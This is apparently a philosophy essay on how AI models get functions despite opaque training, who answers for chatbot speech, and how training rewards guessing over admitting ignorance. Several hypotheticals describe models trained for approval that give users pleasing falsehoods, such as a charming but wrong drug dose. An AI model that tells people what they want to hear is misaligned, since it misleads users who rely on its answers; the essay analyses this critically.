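Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, separates three sources of opacity: corporate or state secrecy, people's lack of technical skill, and the character and scale of machine learning itself. An expert can make up for someone else's lack of skill, so it raises no special problem about functions. But machine learning can make two different things opaque, the course of training and the finished model. That leaves three cases:

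- A history is secret if the company does not disclose what it trained the model on or what it rewarded.
- A history is untraceable if nobody can work out how it produced a particular tendency, even with the full record.
- A mechanism is unreadable if nobody can tell from the finished weights how the model arrives at its answers.

A secret training history may be simple. A firm might fine-tune a small model on 500 questions and never tell anyone which ones. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits Cynthia Rudin with the similar point that some models are black boxes to everyone because they are complex, while others are proprietary and are black boxes only to people without access to them.

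The training procedure is well understood. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) points out that students in a first course on machine learning often have to program its central step themselves. But even with the full record, nobody can follow the course of a particular training run, in which each small adjustment depends on the weights left by all the earlier ones. Similarly, a mother can know exactly how a school teaches spelling without knowing which lesson taught her son to spell "rhythm". Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes knowing a program's algorithm from knowing how the program actually ran on particular hardware and data.

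A trained neural network is hard to understand because no engineer wrote it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that neural networks "aren't built; they're grown", and that researchers therefore typically do not know how their models perform a task. Interpretability research tries to find out by studying the network's internal workings. A company can publish a model's weights while keeping its training secret, so researchers can sometimes study the mechanism without knowing its history.

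### What opacity hides

On an etiological theory, an opaque history hides a thing's function but does not remove it. Archaeologists have found many hollow bronze objects from Roman times, each with twelve faces and a round hole in every face. Nobody knows what they were for. Presumably their makers knew, and the objects still have their function even though that history has been lost.

Hundertmark (2023), in *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics*, reports that critics object to theories on which the content of a mental state depends on its history, on the grounds that we can't know the content if we don't know the history. The objection is not very worrying for hearts, because what a heart does is a good clue to what it is for. William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood around the body more than two centuries before Darwin explained how hearts could have evolved.

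A chatbot's behaviour is a poorer clue, because quite different training histories can lead to the same answer. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, supposes that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. Nobody retrains the model, and it still answers "Warsaw", which is also what most people write because they have not yet heard the news. The model has failed if its task is to name the capital, but succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams argues that we should use the training history to decide between these tasks, which someone who sees only the answer cannot do.

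*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that people often overstate the importance of technical opacity, since developers can disclose substantial information about even the most opaque algorithm. The most useful disclosures for working out the functions of a model's outputs would be the instructions to raters, the answer keys and the scoring programs. There is a good case that the answers are supposed to be true if raters must look up every claim in a reference work, but a weak one if they only report which answer they enjoyed more. A list of the books and websites used in pre-training would help less, since pre-training rewards true and false text alike. Researchers who audit models for hidden objectives instead work back from the finished model to what training rewarded.

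Even a complete training record might not settle whether a model's answers are supposed to be true or only to seem true. Their function would then be indeterminate rather than hidden, so further disclosure would not reveal it.

Even a user who has found a chatbot reliable may have reason to care how it was trained. On a view called computational reliabilism, which *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* takes from Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, researchers may believe an AI system's results if the process behind them yields trustworthy results most of the time. A traveller who has checked 200 train times from a chatbot and found 198 correct has good grounds for trusting the next one, whatever training rewarded. But her record covers only answers she could check. If training rewarded answers for seeming true, the chatbot may do much worse on questions where neither she nor the raters could spot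 a mistake. Knowing the training history would give her a reason to be careful with those questions.

### Parts that nobody designed

Schroeder (2004), in *Functions From Regulation*, uses a stapler to illustrate the ordinary view that an artifact and its parts get their functions from the artifact's designer. The designer put in a spring to push the staples forward, so a spring that has gone slack is defective.

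Secrecy makes no difference to these functions, since the designer knows what the spring is for even if he tells nobody. An unreadable mechanism is a more serious problem. Hurshman raises it in *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024). As *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* presents his argument in order to answer it, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A component gets a function from its makers' intentions only if they have suitable beliefs about how it works.
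2. Engineers have no such beliefs about the components of opaque neural networks.
3. So these components get no functions from the engineers' intentions.

This conclusion applies only to components. Engineers who build a chatbot to answer factual questions know what the whole chatbot is for, and a false answer fails to do what they intended even if they cannot explain what produced it. The conclusion also does not affect etiological functions. Training can favour a component for what it does without anyone knowing that the component exists, just as natural selection favoured hearts. So if Hurshman is right, the parts of a model whose mechanism is unreadable lack design functions but can still have etiological functions that no one has identified.

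Researchers have begun to learn what some components do, which makes the second premise less secure. Williams describes an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who gave language models the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the network added a particular vector to the one it was working on. The model answered "Warsaw" with this addition and "Poland" without it. The researchers then inserted the same vector while the model was processing other countries, and it turned China into Beijing and Somalia into Mogadishu. The method had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often only moved the right city higher among the model's candidates.

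Engineers who read about this experiment now have a belief about one component. It would be strange if the component acquired its function when they formed that belief, since the model went on answering exactly as before. A defender of Hurshman could reply that a stone becomes a doorstop when somebody notices its weight and puts it against a door. But that person gives the stone a new job, whereas the researchers discovered a job the component was already doing.

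The first premise may also demand too much. Creel discusses "kludges", patches that programmers add to a program because they make it work, not for any principled reason. Climate models contain many of them. A programmer may have very little idea how her patch affects the rest of the model, but its function is to keep the model running, and if the model crashes again she will say that the patch has failed. So a minimal belief about what a part achieves seems to be enough to give it a function. The patch still differs from the components of a neural network, because the programmer chose it for a purpose, whereas no engineer chose the vector that turns Poland into Warsaw. Hurshman's argument is more persuasive if it relies on this difference rather than on how much the makers know.

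Opacity also makes causal-role theories hard to apply. According to *Making sense of transformer success*, Cummins requires an explanation to match each part of a task to the component that carries it out, and researchers can hardly do this for language models. But this is again a limit on what researchers know, since a component can contribute to a task before anyone has found it.

### Deployment functions

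*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* tries to give components functions that come from people's intentions, even if nobody has any beliefs about them. It does so in two steps:

1. An AI system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X.
2. A component has the deployment function of doing F if, by doing F, it contributes to the system's deployment function.

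The paper's main example is ancient Roman concrete, which is unusually durable in seawater because it contains minerals that form tiny plates and resist fractures. The Romans could not have conceived of these plates, but they intended the concrete to withstand the sea, and the plates help it do so. The paper concludes that forming plates was the minerals' function all along.

The same reasoning applies to the vector in Merullo's experiment. If a company deploys the model to answer factual questions, the component that adds the vector has the function of getting from countries to capitals, because that is how it helps the model answer them. The component had this function before anyone discovered it. This avoids the odd result that it acquired the function when the engineers read about it. Training history no longer matters either, so a chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions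 has that function even if training rewarded it only for predicting text.

An example from *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* shows the appeal of basing a program's function on its deployment. Amazon developed a program for screening job applications that systematically disadvantaged women. Suppose it had learned from past hiring decisions that favoured men. On an etiological theory, giving women low scores might then have been just what its training shaped it to do. But if Amazon meant the program to find the best applicants, it seems more natural to say that it failed at its deployment function.

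The paper claims that its account, unlike Cummins's, also allows for malfunction. Because the whole system is supposed to do something, a component that does not make its contribution is defective and not merely playing a different role. This is plausible for the system but less straightforward for a component. The definition gives a component a function because of a contribution it makes, and a broken component makes none, so the definition as it stands gives us no reason to say that the broken component still has the function.

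The paper's mention of a component's "characteristic contribution" suggests a way to repair the definition. Suppose a component usually maps countries to their capitals, but maps Australia to Sydney. Its successes with other countries show what its contribution is, and it fails to make that contribution for Australia. This repair covers occasional failures but not a component that has never worked, which could count as defective under a design theory if somebody had intended it to work. But nobody designs the components of a neural network individually, so the account may not need to cover such cases.

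A further claim is that deployment functions suit interpretability research better than etiological functions do. Researchers usually want to predict a model's failures or make it more useful, so they ask how its components help with present tasks. This describes much of the research fairly, but it doesn't make the practical work any easier. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists identifying components' functional roles as an unsolved problem. One difficulty is the "Hydra effect", in which other components compensate when researchers disable one. If researchers disable the component that adds the vector for capitals and the model still answers "Warsaw" because another component has taken over, they might wrongly conclude that the first component had contributed nothing.

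*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) asks what could make a component represent cats, rather than dogs or cat-shaped things, and mentions training examples as one of several possible answers. Deployment functions offer another. If a vet uses the model to sort photographs of cats, the component helps her by responding to cats, and it makes a mistake when it responds to a cat-shaped cushion. But if a toy shop uses the same model to find cat-shaped things, the cushion is a correct result. The component would then represent different things in the two businesses, although its workings and training are the same.

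### Changes of use and conflicts of purpose

A change in how an artifact is used may change its function. Factories once made pipe cleaners for smokers, and now make many of them for children's crafts. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026), which discusses laws as a kind of artifact, borrows the legal philosopher Kenneth Ehrenberg's distinction between "design function" and "use function". Ehrenberg objects that theories built on design functions overlook how an artifact's function can change, or differ between its creator and later users. Even philosophers who largely equate an artifact's proper function with its design function accept that a new use can eventually become its proper function.

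Pipe cleaners acquired their new function gradually, as many people bought them for it. For a deployment function, one person's use can be enough. Suppose a swindler uses a chatbot to write convincing but false investment advice. By the paper's definition, the chatbot now has the function of producing such advice, and it fails if it inserts an accurate warning that scares off a victim. A defender could reply that it fails only relative to the swindler's purpose, but then every claim about failure has to mention somebody's purpose. A defender could instead count only established uses, but then functions depend on history again, though on the history of use rather than of training.

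Conflicts between developers and users raise the same problem in a more ordinary form. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to keep people talking, while its users want to learn facts. A charming falsehood that leads to another hour of conversation serves the company's purpose and defeats the users'. The definition can count both purposes without contradiction, since it covers people who deploy a system as well as people who use it. Similarly, if a dishonest dealer winds back a car's mileage counter, the false reading does what he wants and fails the buyer who relies on it. But nobody would settle their dispute by saying that the counter worked for one and malfunctioned for the other. We would want to say that the dealer should not have used it that way, and the theory of deployment functions does not determine whose purpose should prevail.

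Deployment functions are not always easier to discover than etiological ones. A company may advertise a chatbot as a source of facts while mainly intending it to keep people talking, and it can keep this intention as secret as its training data. Users at least know what they are using the chatbot for.

### Two models with the same weights

The theories disagree most clearly about models that differ only in their history. Suppose two companies fine-tune identical copies of a pre-trained model on the same questions, with the same software. The first scores each answer against a key that experts have checked. The second scores each answer only by how much raters like it, and the raters know nothing about the subjects. By coincidence, they like exactly the answers that the key marks as correct. Every score is therefore the same, so the software makes the same adjustments, and the two models end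 up with identical weights.

Both companies deploy their models to answer factual questions. A user asks each model whether a person on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye, a question that did not come up in training. Each answers "Yes, easily." The answer is false, but the user is delighted.

| Theory of function | Model trained for accuracy | Model trained for approval |
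|---|---|---|
| Etiological | The answer is a failure | The answer is a success, since the user likes it |
| Design | A failure, if the makers wanted accuracy | Depends on why the makers rewarded approval |
| Causal-role | Not a failure | Not a failure |
| Deployment | A failure | A failure |

The design theory doesn't settle whether the second model's false answer is a failure, because a company can reward one thing in the hope of getting another. The second company may have wanted accurate answers and used the raters' approval as a convenient sign of accuracy. In that case, the false answer is a failure by the company's standards, even though training favoured it. If the company wanted only to please people, the answer is a success.

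The functions an etiological account assigns to the models may also change over time. On Graham's definition, both models could come to have the function of producing true beliefs if the companies keep them in service because users gain from accurate answers. The difference between the models would then be greatest at release.

Two things can have the same structure but different functions. One model can therefore have failed when the other has not, even if no engineer could find any difference between them, though many people will find this hard to believe. *Teleofunction in the service of computational individuation* (2024) describes an electronic gate that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. The gate's wiring does not determine whether it computes "and" or "or". If high voltage stands for "true" and low for "false", it computes "and". If we swap these meanings,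 the same gate computes "or", because its output is "true" unless both inputs are "false".

This shows that identical weights do not guarantee identical functions, but it gives less support to the claim that history makes the difference. Someone who wants to know whether the gate computes "and" or "or" would naturally look at the machine it is part of and at how people read the machine's output. This is closer to asking what people deploy the gate for than to asking about its history.

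The case resembles one that the philosopher Donald Davidson described in 1987. He imagined that lightning destroys him as he stands in a swamp and, by pure chance, turns a nearby dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. This copy, Swampman, goes on to greet Davidson's friends. Swampman's heart pumps blood, but no earlier heart helped to produce it. On an etiological theory based on ancestry, it therefore has no function, at least at first, and would not be malfunctioning if it stopped. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes theories that tie the content of mental states to such functions. On these theories, Swampman would seem to be thinking about his dinner, but his thoughts would not be about anything. Critics regard this as a decisive objection. Defenders such as Millikan accept the result and reply that a theory of real hearts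 and minds need not fit our intuitions about impossible accidents.

A swamp model would be one whose weights appeared on a disk by chance after a power surge. On an etiological theory, its answer about the Great Wall would be neither a success nor a failure, because no training favoured any answer. But it would have a deployment function as soon as somebody used it to answer questions. Swampman's heart has no deployment function, because nobody deployed it, so the theory of deployment functions avoids the objection only for artifacts, which is enough for a theory about AI systems.

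Millikan's reply is weaker for AI than for animals. People commonly use a model for something other than what its training favoured, even though two different training runs are almost as unlikely to produce identical weights as lightning is to produce Swampman. For example, a company might publish the weights of a model that it trained to be pleasant company, and a hospital might download them to answer questions about drug doses. If the model pleasantly gives a nurse the wrong dose, an etiological theorist has to say that it has performed its function. She can add that it has failed at the task the hospital gave it. The nurse would probably not find that distinction helpful, and the hospital has reason to withdraw the model whichever theory is right.

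The hospital would still want to know that the company rewarded charm in training, because this is among the best evidence it has about where the model will go wrong. The hospital cannot read the weights. If it could, it could predict the model's mistakes without knowing the history, since a model with identical weights would make the same mistakes given the same input and settings, even if it had been trained for accuracy.

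## Arguments on who is responsible for what an AI system says

A hospital's chatbot might give a nurse the wrong drug dose. Even if chatbots cannot assert anything, as Butlin and Viebahn argue, the hospital may have asserted through the chatbot that the dose was correct, as a company asserts things through a spokesperson. Philosophers call this "proxy assertion", and they call the party the proxy speaks for the "principal".

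### A child sent to buy flour

In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, Nickel (2013) compares machines that produce language to a child on an errand. Bart gives his eight-year-old daughter Lisa money to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. He doesn't know what it will cost or which brands the shop sells, so he leaves the details to her. Lisa has to speak well enough to buy flour, but she doesn't need an adult's general competence. If she does the job adequately and somebody asks why she bought whole wheat flour, the question should go to Bart.

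Nickel therefore splits the speaker's role in two. Lisa supplies the words, and Bart is ultimately responsible for what she does with them. Nickel thinks some machines can play Lisa's part. A thermometer can't, because its designer knows exactly what it will show at each temperature. But Google Maps, rather than an engineer, composed the driving directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that it gave Nickel, and perhaps no human had ever considered them.

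Nickel finds it absurd to hold a program accountable for an assertion or a promise. He thinks responsibility lies with people or companies, or "with nobody at all", and expects law and custom to settle which. He imagines a program that sells plane tickets without accounting for a recent price rise. The company claims that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. If nothing settles whom the program speaks for, the company can keep the sales it likes and disown the others.

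The comparison with Lisa is least helpful when something goes wrong. If she spends the money on sweets, Bart will be cross with her. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, considers how principals and proxies can each be responsible for their own contributions, for example when a landlord sells a property through an estate agent. The buyer can blame an agent who invents a planning permission, but there is no point in blaming a program that does the same. The program's share of the responsibility must therefore go to the landlord, the program's makers or nobody.

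### Tax letters and police robots

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, argue that a machine could itself perform speech acts as a proxy. They begin with a human tax collector. A state that taxes income at 6 per cent is already committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, and the collector puts that commitment into effect when he writes to demand the money. To do this, he only has to have the authority to write and keep within the state's commitments. He doesn't need the complicated intentions that Grice's account of communication requires.

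Green and Michel then replace the official with two imaginary machines in a German district. One is a program connected to traffic cameras, which detects a driver doing 100 km/h where the limit is 80 and sends her a letter demanding 50 euros. Green and Michel doubt that it asserts that she owes the money, because they think it has no more of a mind than an automatic supermarket till. The other is a police robot that patrols the hard shoulder, asks drivers why they were speeding, and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They argue that the best explanation of its behaviour would include beliefs and objectives, though not consciousness, so it could assert things and issue warnings on behalf of the police department. They claim only that such a robot is technologically possible.

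Green and Michel's argument relies on the premise that a machine performs a speech act if it produces words as a proxy and the words fall within its principal's commitments. The letter-writing program seems to meet this condition too, yet they doubt that it asserts anything. The premise must therefore apply only to machines that have objectives. We would then have to decide whether a chatbot has objectives before applying the premise to it, which is hardly easier than deciding whether it has beliefs or intentions.

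Arora sets a lower standard. Williams and Bayne say it counts even talking clocks and thermometers as making proxy assertions. That sounds too generous for clocks, but it fits the driver's situation well. The district is claiming 50 euros from her, and she can't refuse to pay on the grounds that the program had no objectives.

### Whose speech it is

The district decided on the fines and Bart decided on the flour, but it is much less clear who could be the principal when a user asks a general-purpose chatbot what caused the First World War. The developer may have no view on the question, and the user is trying to find out. Williams and Bayne think this problem may defeat proxy accounts. Following Ori Freiman, they point out that an algorithm generates the answer with no direct human involvement. By contrast, a person recorded "Please mind the gap", and your brother wrote the text message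 that your phone reads out. They think the police example avoids the problem only because the department endorses in advance whatever its system sends out.

Defenders can accept this limit. On their view, a bank's chatbot may speak for the bank about its fees, even though the same model speaks for nobody on a general website. Similarly, an employee's letter on a firm's headed paper can commit the firm in a way that the same employee's private letter does not.

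Defenders could also say that a company can be committed to an answer without having asserted it. Green and Michel make a similar point about conditional assertions. Suppose that in October 2020 someone asserted that Joe Biden would tackle the pandemic if he won the election. She did not assert that he would tackle it, but once he won, she was committed to that claim and was mistaken if he didn't. Similarly, a company that undertakes to stand behind its chatbot's answers becomes committed to each answer, including those that nobody at the company has read. That commitment may give a user who relied on a false answer sufficient grounds to complain.

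Butlin and Viebahn have another objection to the proxy account, which applies even when it is obvious who the principal is. As Williams and Bayne report it, some proxies only read out a script, so they convey someone else's assertion and make none themselves. Other proxies can interpret the principal, as a press secretary does when a journalist asks an unexpected question. These proxies make assertions about what the principal believes, and listeners can sanction them for getting it wrong. A chatbot that only conveys its principal's assertions therefore asserts nothing itself, and one that interprets its principal needs the capacities that the proxy account was meant to do without.

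This is a serious objection to the view that chatbots themselves make assertions, but a weaker one to the view that somebody else makes assertions through them, which Butlin and Viebahn accept can happen. If the hospital's chatbot is a conduit, the hospital asserted the wrong dose, and the nurse can blame it. Williams and Bayne object that treating chatbots as conduits overlooks how much more they do than a loudspeaker. But Nickel's account allows for this, because on his view a machine can compose the words while someone else is responsible for the claim.

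Butlin and Viebahn's description of interpreters also seems too narrow. If an estate agent tells a buyer that the roof is ten years old, he is talking about the roof, not about what the owner believes. His answer is false if the roof is thirty years old, even if the owner has made the same mistake. So a proxy that chooses its own words can make claims about the world, not just report its principal's beliefs, and the principal will have to answer for those claims. This doesn't show that a chatbot understands the claims it makes.

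### AI testimony

Philosophers use "testimony" for telling people things, in court or anywhere else. Most definitions require the speaker to intend to communicate, as Bell (2026) explains in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. They therefore exclude AI systems that have no intentions. Freiman responds by introducing a new category, "AI-testimony", for outputs that resemble testimony.

The directions to Irkutsk suggest why someone might want such a category. A driver can learn the route from them even though no other person knew the whole route and passed it on to her. But she has to understand sentences to learn it, as she would if a friend gave her directions, so she is not just reading an instrument.

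Bell objects that new categories do little to answer the questions that matter, such as when to rely on an AI system. He suggests reasoning about these systems as if they were human testifiers, without supposing that they are. Suppose two chatbots give a patient different advice about a rash. She could treat them like two doctors who disagree, by comparing their records and asking whether either tends to tell patients what they want to hear. This is a sensible way to decide which chatbot to believe, but it is less helpful for deciding who is responsible for the advice, because a doctor who gives dangerous advice can lose her licence and a chatbot has none. Freiman's separate category at least reflects this difference.

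Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, think this difference prevents machines from testifying at all. They share Brandom's view that a speaker has to answer for what she asserts, and conclude that a machine which cannot be responsible for its actions cannot assert anything. They borrow Brandom's example of a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" when it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a light sensor, but she can't take the parrot's word for it. She relies on her own judgement that the parrot is reliable, or on the judgement of whoever told her so.

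According to Sparrow and Flenady, somebody, such as the designer, the manufacturer or a regulator, must vouch for a machine before others can properly rely on it. If a critic challenges an output, the person who vouched for the machine cannot avoid responsibility by replying that the machine said so. A "testimony gap" arises when nobody is in a position to vouch, or when people hold someone responsible for claims she had no means of checking.

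Sparrow and Flenady go too far when they write that a machine's outputs do not in themselves give us reason for belief. They accept that the squawk of the parrot they discuss is reliably correlated with red things, and this makes the squawk evidence even if nobody has noticed the correlation yet. But the parrot can't defend its claim when someone disputes it, which is a good reason to want a person who can.

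### Speaking, giving reasons and paying

Someone who asks who is responsible for a false answer could be asking any of these questions:

- Who was the speaker, so that the claim was theirs?
- Who can give reasons for the claim?
- Who is liable, and so has to pay compensation or accept a penalty?

When a friend gives you wrong directions, your friend is the speaker, can give the reasons for them, and is responsible for any harm that results. In other cases, different parties fill these roles. When a press officer announces that her company's new kettle is safe, the company is the speaker, its engineers can give the reasons, and the company is liable if the kettle catches fire, though its insurer may end up paying.

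An opaque training history mainly makes it harder to give reasons for what a chatbot says. A hospital can adopt a chatbot's answers as its own without knowing how the chatbot was trained, and a court can order the hospital to pay for harm from a wrong dose. But if a nurse asks why the chatbot recommended that dose, perhaps nobody can tell her.

Even so, "Why that dose?" can be a question about how the chatbot produced the answer or about what evidence supports it. Opacity only prevents people from answering the first question. A pharmacist can check the dose in a reference book without knowing anything about the chatbot, just as a man who has forgotten where he learned the date of a battle can look up the date. Sparrow and Flenady similarly allow someone with a record of sound judgement to vouch for a machine because she has seen it perform reliably over time, even if she can't fully explain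 how it works.

When a system's history is secret, it can also be hard to tell who deserves blame. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to send drivers past its shops. A driver who gets a slow route can't tell from the route whether the engineers made a mistake or deceived her. She may have a claim against the company either way, but she would be much angrier about the deception.

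### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines which learn can do harm for which nobody is responsible. Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes one of his examples. A lift in an office building studies the movements of its passengers and adjusts itself to shorten their waiting times. One day it leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which proves very expensive. The argument runs roughly as follows:

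1. People are responsible for an event only if they could have predicted and controlled it.
2. The lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory, so the manufacturer could not predict or control what it did that day.
3. Nobody else could do so either.
4. So nobody is responsible.

The same reasoning seems to apply to a chatbot's false answer, which nobody at the company chose or foresaw.

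An obvious reply is that choosing to deploy an unpredictable system is itself a reason to hold a company responsible for what the system says. Suppose a chatbot answers a million questions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong. The company doesn't know which of tomorrow's answers will be wrong, but it knows about a thousand will be. If a man lets a dog that often bites run loose in a playground, he can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know which child it would bite. Premise 1 is therefore false if it requires people to foresee the particular event.

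Others reach similar conclusions with different arguments. Sparrow and Flenady quote Carissa Véliz and Joanna Bryson, who both hold that people are responsible for algorithms and robots as they are for other tools. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces ethical failures in AI to human design choices and accountability arrangements, even where opacity limits people's control.

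Matthias accepts that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning in the manual, but he regards this as a separate matter. The distinction matters little for liability, because the executive wants to recover his losses, whether the manufacturer pays for stranding him or for selling a lift that might strand him.

The distinction matters more for blame. Suppose a company tests its chatbot carefully, publishes the error rate, and warns users to check important answers. If the chatbot also prevents far more mistakes than it causes, the company may have done nothing wrong by releasing it. A false answer would then be closer to an accident, which is how critics such as Daniel Tigard see the case of the lift. A legal system could still make the company pay, as some do with owners who took every precaution with a dangerous animal. So a company's choice to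 deploy a system can justify making the company liable, but it justifies blame only if the choice was careless or worse.

Löhr thinks that conversation creates a further gap, which this reply doesn't close. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sunday and it isn't, she owes an apology to you in particular, not to the public. Löhr accepts that Amazon is responsible if a customer orders chocolate through its assistant Alexa and receives socks. But he imagines a future version that keeps learning from its owner and wrongly tells her that the sun is shining. Amazon warned her that the chatbot would make mistakes while it learned, so Löhr thinks it would be inappropriate to resent Amazon. He concludes that we must either extend the notion of responsibility to the chatbot or deny that it said anything, and he prefers the first option.

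The example shows that Amazon hasn't guaranteed each remark, but not that somebody else owes the owner an apology. If a shop sells her a barometer and warns her that it needs a week to settle, nobody owes her an apology when it wrongly points to "fair" on the second day. Löhr would answer that a chatbot is different, because we can only make sense of a conversation with it in terms of statements, promises and requests. But people also talk about what a barometer says, and Williams and Bayne's notion of proto-assertion lets us describe chatbots without giving them a full speaker's responsibilities. Holding the chatbot responsible would also do little for the owner, since the chatbot has no money to compensate her and probably wouldn't be sorry.

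### Assertion only with grounds that others can check

Jülich's norm for machines, called the Brouwerian assertibility constraint in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, concerns the ability to give reasons. In high-stakes matters it requires a certificate, which might consist of cited records and a calculation that others can audit. A matter is high-stakes if the system's outputs can affect public debate or someone's legal status, health, liberty or comparable basic interests. Jülich recommends treating doubtful cases as high-stakes.

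The system gives one of three verdicts: Asserted, Denied or Undetermined. "Undetermined" means the available grounds are not good enough to assert or deny the claim, not that it is partly true. The verdict may change when new evidence becomes public.

Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.62, and the bank treats anyone above 0.5 as creditworthy. An ordinary program would report that she is creditworthy. Under the constraint, the verdict depends on how accurate the bank can show the score to be. If it can prove that the score is off by at most 0.05, the correct figure is at least 0.57, and the model's result is secure. If the error could be as large as 0.2, the correct figure might be as low as 0.42, and the system has to return "Undetermined". Besides a secure score, the verdict requires that the applicant be able to examine and contest the grounds for it.

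Jülich also argues that a system restricted to "yes" and "no" cannot generally satisfy the constraint. If it answered every question in its field and had a sound certificate for every answer, it would be a method for settling all of them. Where no such method exists, the system must sometimes abstain. A company therefore can't remove the "Undetermined" verdict just because customers dislike it.

The constraint suits systems with opaque training histories, because a certificate can show the evidence for a claim even if nobody can trace how the model arrived at it. The person who vouches for a machine's output, in Sparrow and Flenady's account, can also cite the certificate as well as the machine's past record.

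But abstaining can do harm too. If a father asks whether the mushroom his daughter has just eaten is poisonous, and the system answers only "Undetermined", he may lose precious time. The constraint forbids only categorical verdicts, so it seems to allow the system to add that he should call a poison centre at once. Designers would have to provide for this, since the constraint doesn't require it.

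It also matters who decides whether a certificate is good enough. A chatbot might cite ten real studies that don't support its claim, and most users won't read them. Jülich wants the standards of evidence to be public and open to challenge, which would help if independent experts examined them. If a hospital sets the standard too low, it is at least partly responsible for the resulting errors.

The constraint also doesn't settle who is liable, and it could even give the hospital a new excuse. Suppose the chatbot's certificate includes a flawed study and a doctor prescribes the wrong drug. The hospital might argue that she should have spotted the flaw because she had the evidence in front of her. But if she had five minutes with the patient and the certificate ran to forty pages, the hospital would be blaming her for a mistake she had no real chance to catch.

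## Experiments on what training rewards

A system that followed Jülich's constraint would answer "Undetermined" whenever it lacked grounds that others could check. Most tests that developers use to compare language models give such an answer no more credit than a wrong one. This matters on an etiological theory because the function of an answer depends on what training favoured, and a company can reward its chatbot for guessing even if it has written that the chatbot should admit ignorance.

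### The written aims

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026) describes the character the company wants its Claude models to have. Its honesty rules are stricter than those most people live by. Claude should not tell even white lies, such as claiming to love a disappointing present. It should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, which is the belief norm, and convey exactly as much confidence as it has. The constitution also requires that Claude's confidence rest on evidence, which is closer to the justification norm.

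The rules apply only to sincere assertions, which are first-person claims that something is true. Anthropic contrasts these with "performative assertions", which both parties know are not direct expressions of the speaker's own views. If a user asks Claude to write a persuasive essay, play a part or even lie to her, falsehoods in the reply do not break the rules. Claude can also explain what a tarot card means without claiming that tarot works. Philosophers treat actors and novelists in much the same way.

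Both parties must know about the performance, and this limits what a business can do with it. A firm that builds a product on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but it may not have Claude claim to be human when a user sincerely asks, because the user would take the claim as sincere and only the firm would know it was an act.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) serves a similar purpose for the models behind ChatGPT. It ranks indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification above giving confident information that may be wrong. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the commentator thezvi lists "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" (that is, don't just tell people what they want to hear) among the February 2025 edition's user-level rules, which a user can override by request. This partly serves the same purpose as Anthropic's distinction, since a user who asks for a sketch about a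 swindler suspends the rule against lying for the length of the sketch.

Both documents are good evidence of design functions. A confident falsehood given in answer to a sincere factual question fails to do what the makers say they intended. The documents are weaker evidence of etiological functions, because a written rule is part of a model's history only if it affected the weights. A rule can affect the weights if it is used in training, and Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank responses. If the ranking puts "I'm not sure" above a confident guess, and training then makes admissions of uncertainty more likely, the makers' aim has become part of what training favoured.

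But whoever ranks the responses cannot see what Claude believes, and has to go by signs of it. Writing a rule also does not ensure that a model follows it, so compliance has to be tested. Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document's ideals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise presents its rules as partly a description of current models and partly a target. On the same day in March 2026, Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the rules, including those on honesty and factuality.

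### Falsehoods learned from true text

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) investigate why models produce plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

Part of their explanation is that a model pre-trained on text with no false sentences would still learn to produce some, because many facts follow no pattern. A model can learn to spell a new word from the spelling of other words, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

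Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing two tasks, producing sentences and sorting them into valid ones and errors. They turn the model into a sorter by counting a sentence as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Then they test the sorter on a mixture, half of it training text and half of it errors chosen at random. The result is:

error rate in producing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V/E − δ

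Here V is the largest number of valid responses to any question, and E is the smallest number of erroneous ones. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model's output and the training text fall above the threshold.

A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so V/E is about 0.005. If the sorter is wrong about 10 per cent of the time and δ is near zero, the model will err at least 19 per cent of the time. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because otherwise a simple rescaling of the probabilities would reduce the penalty.

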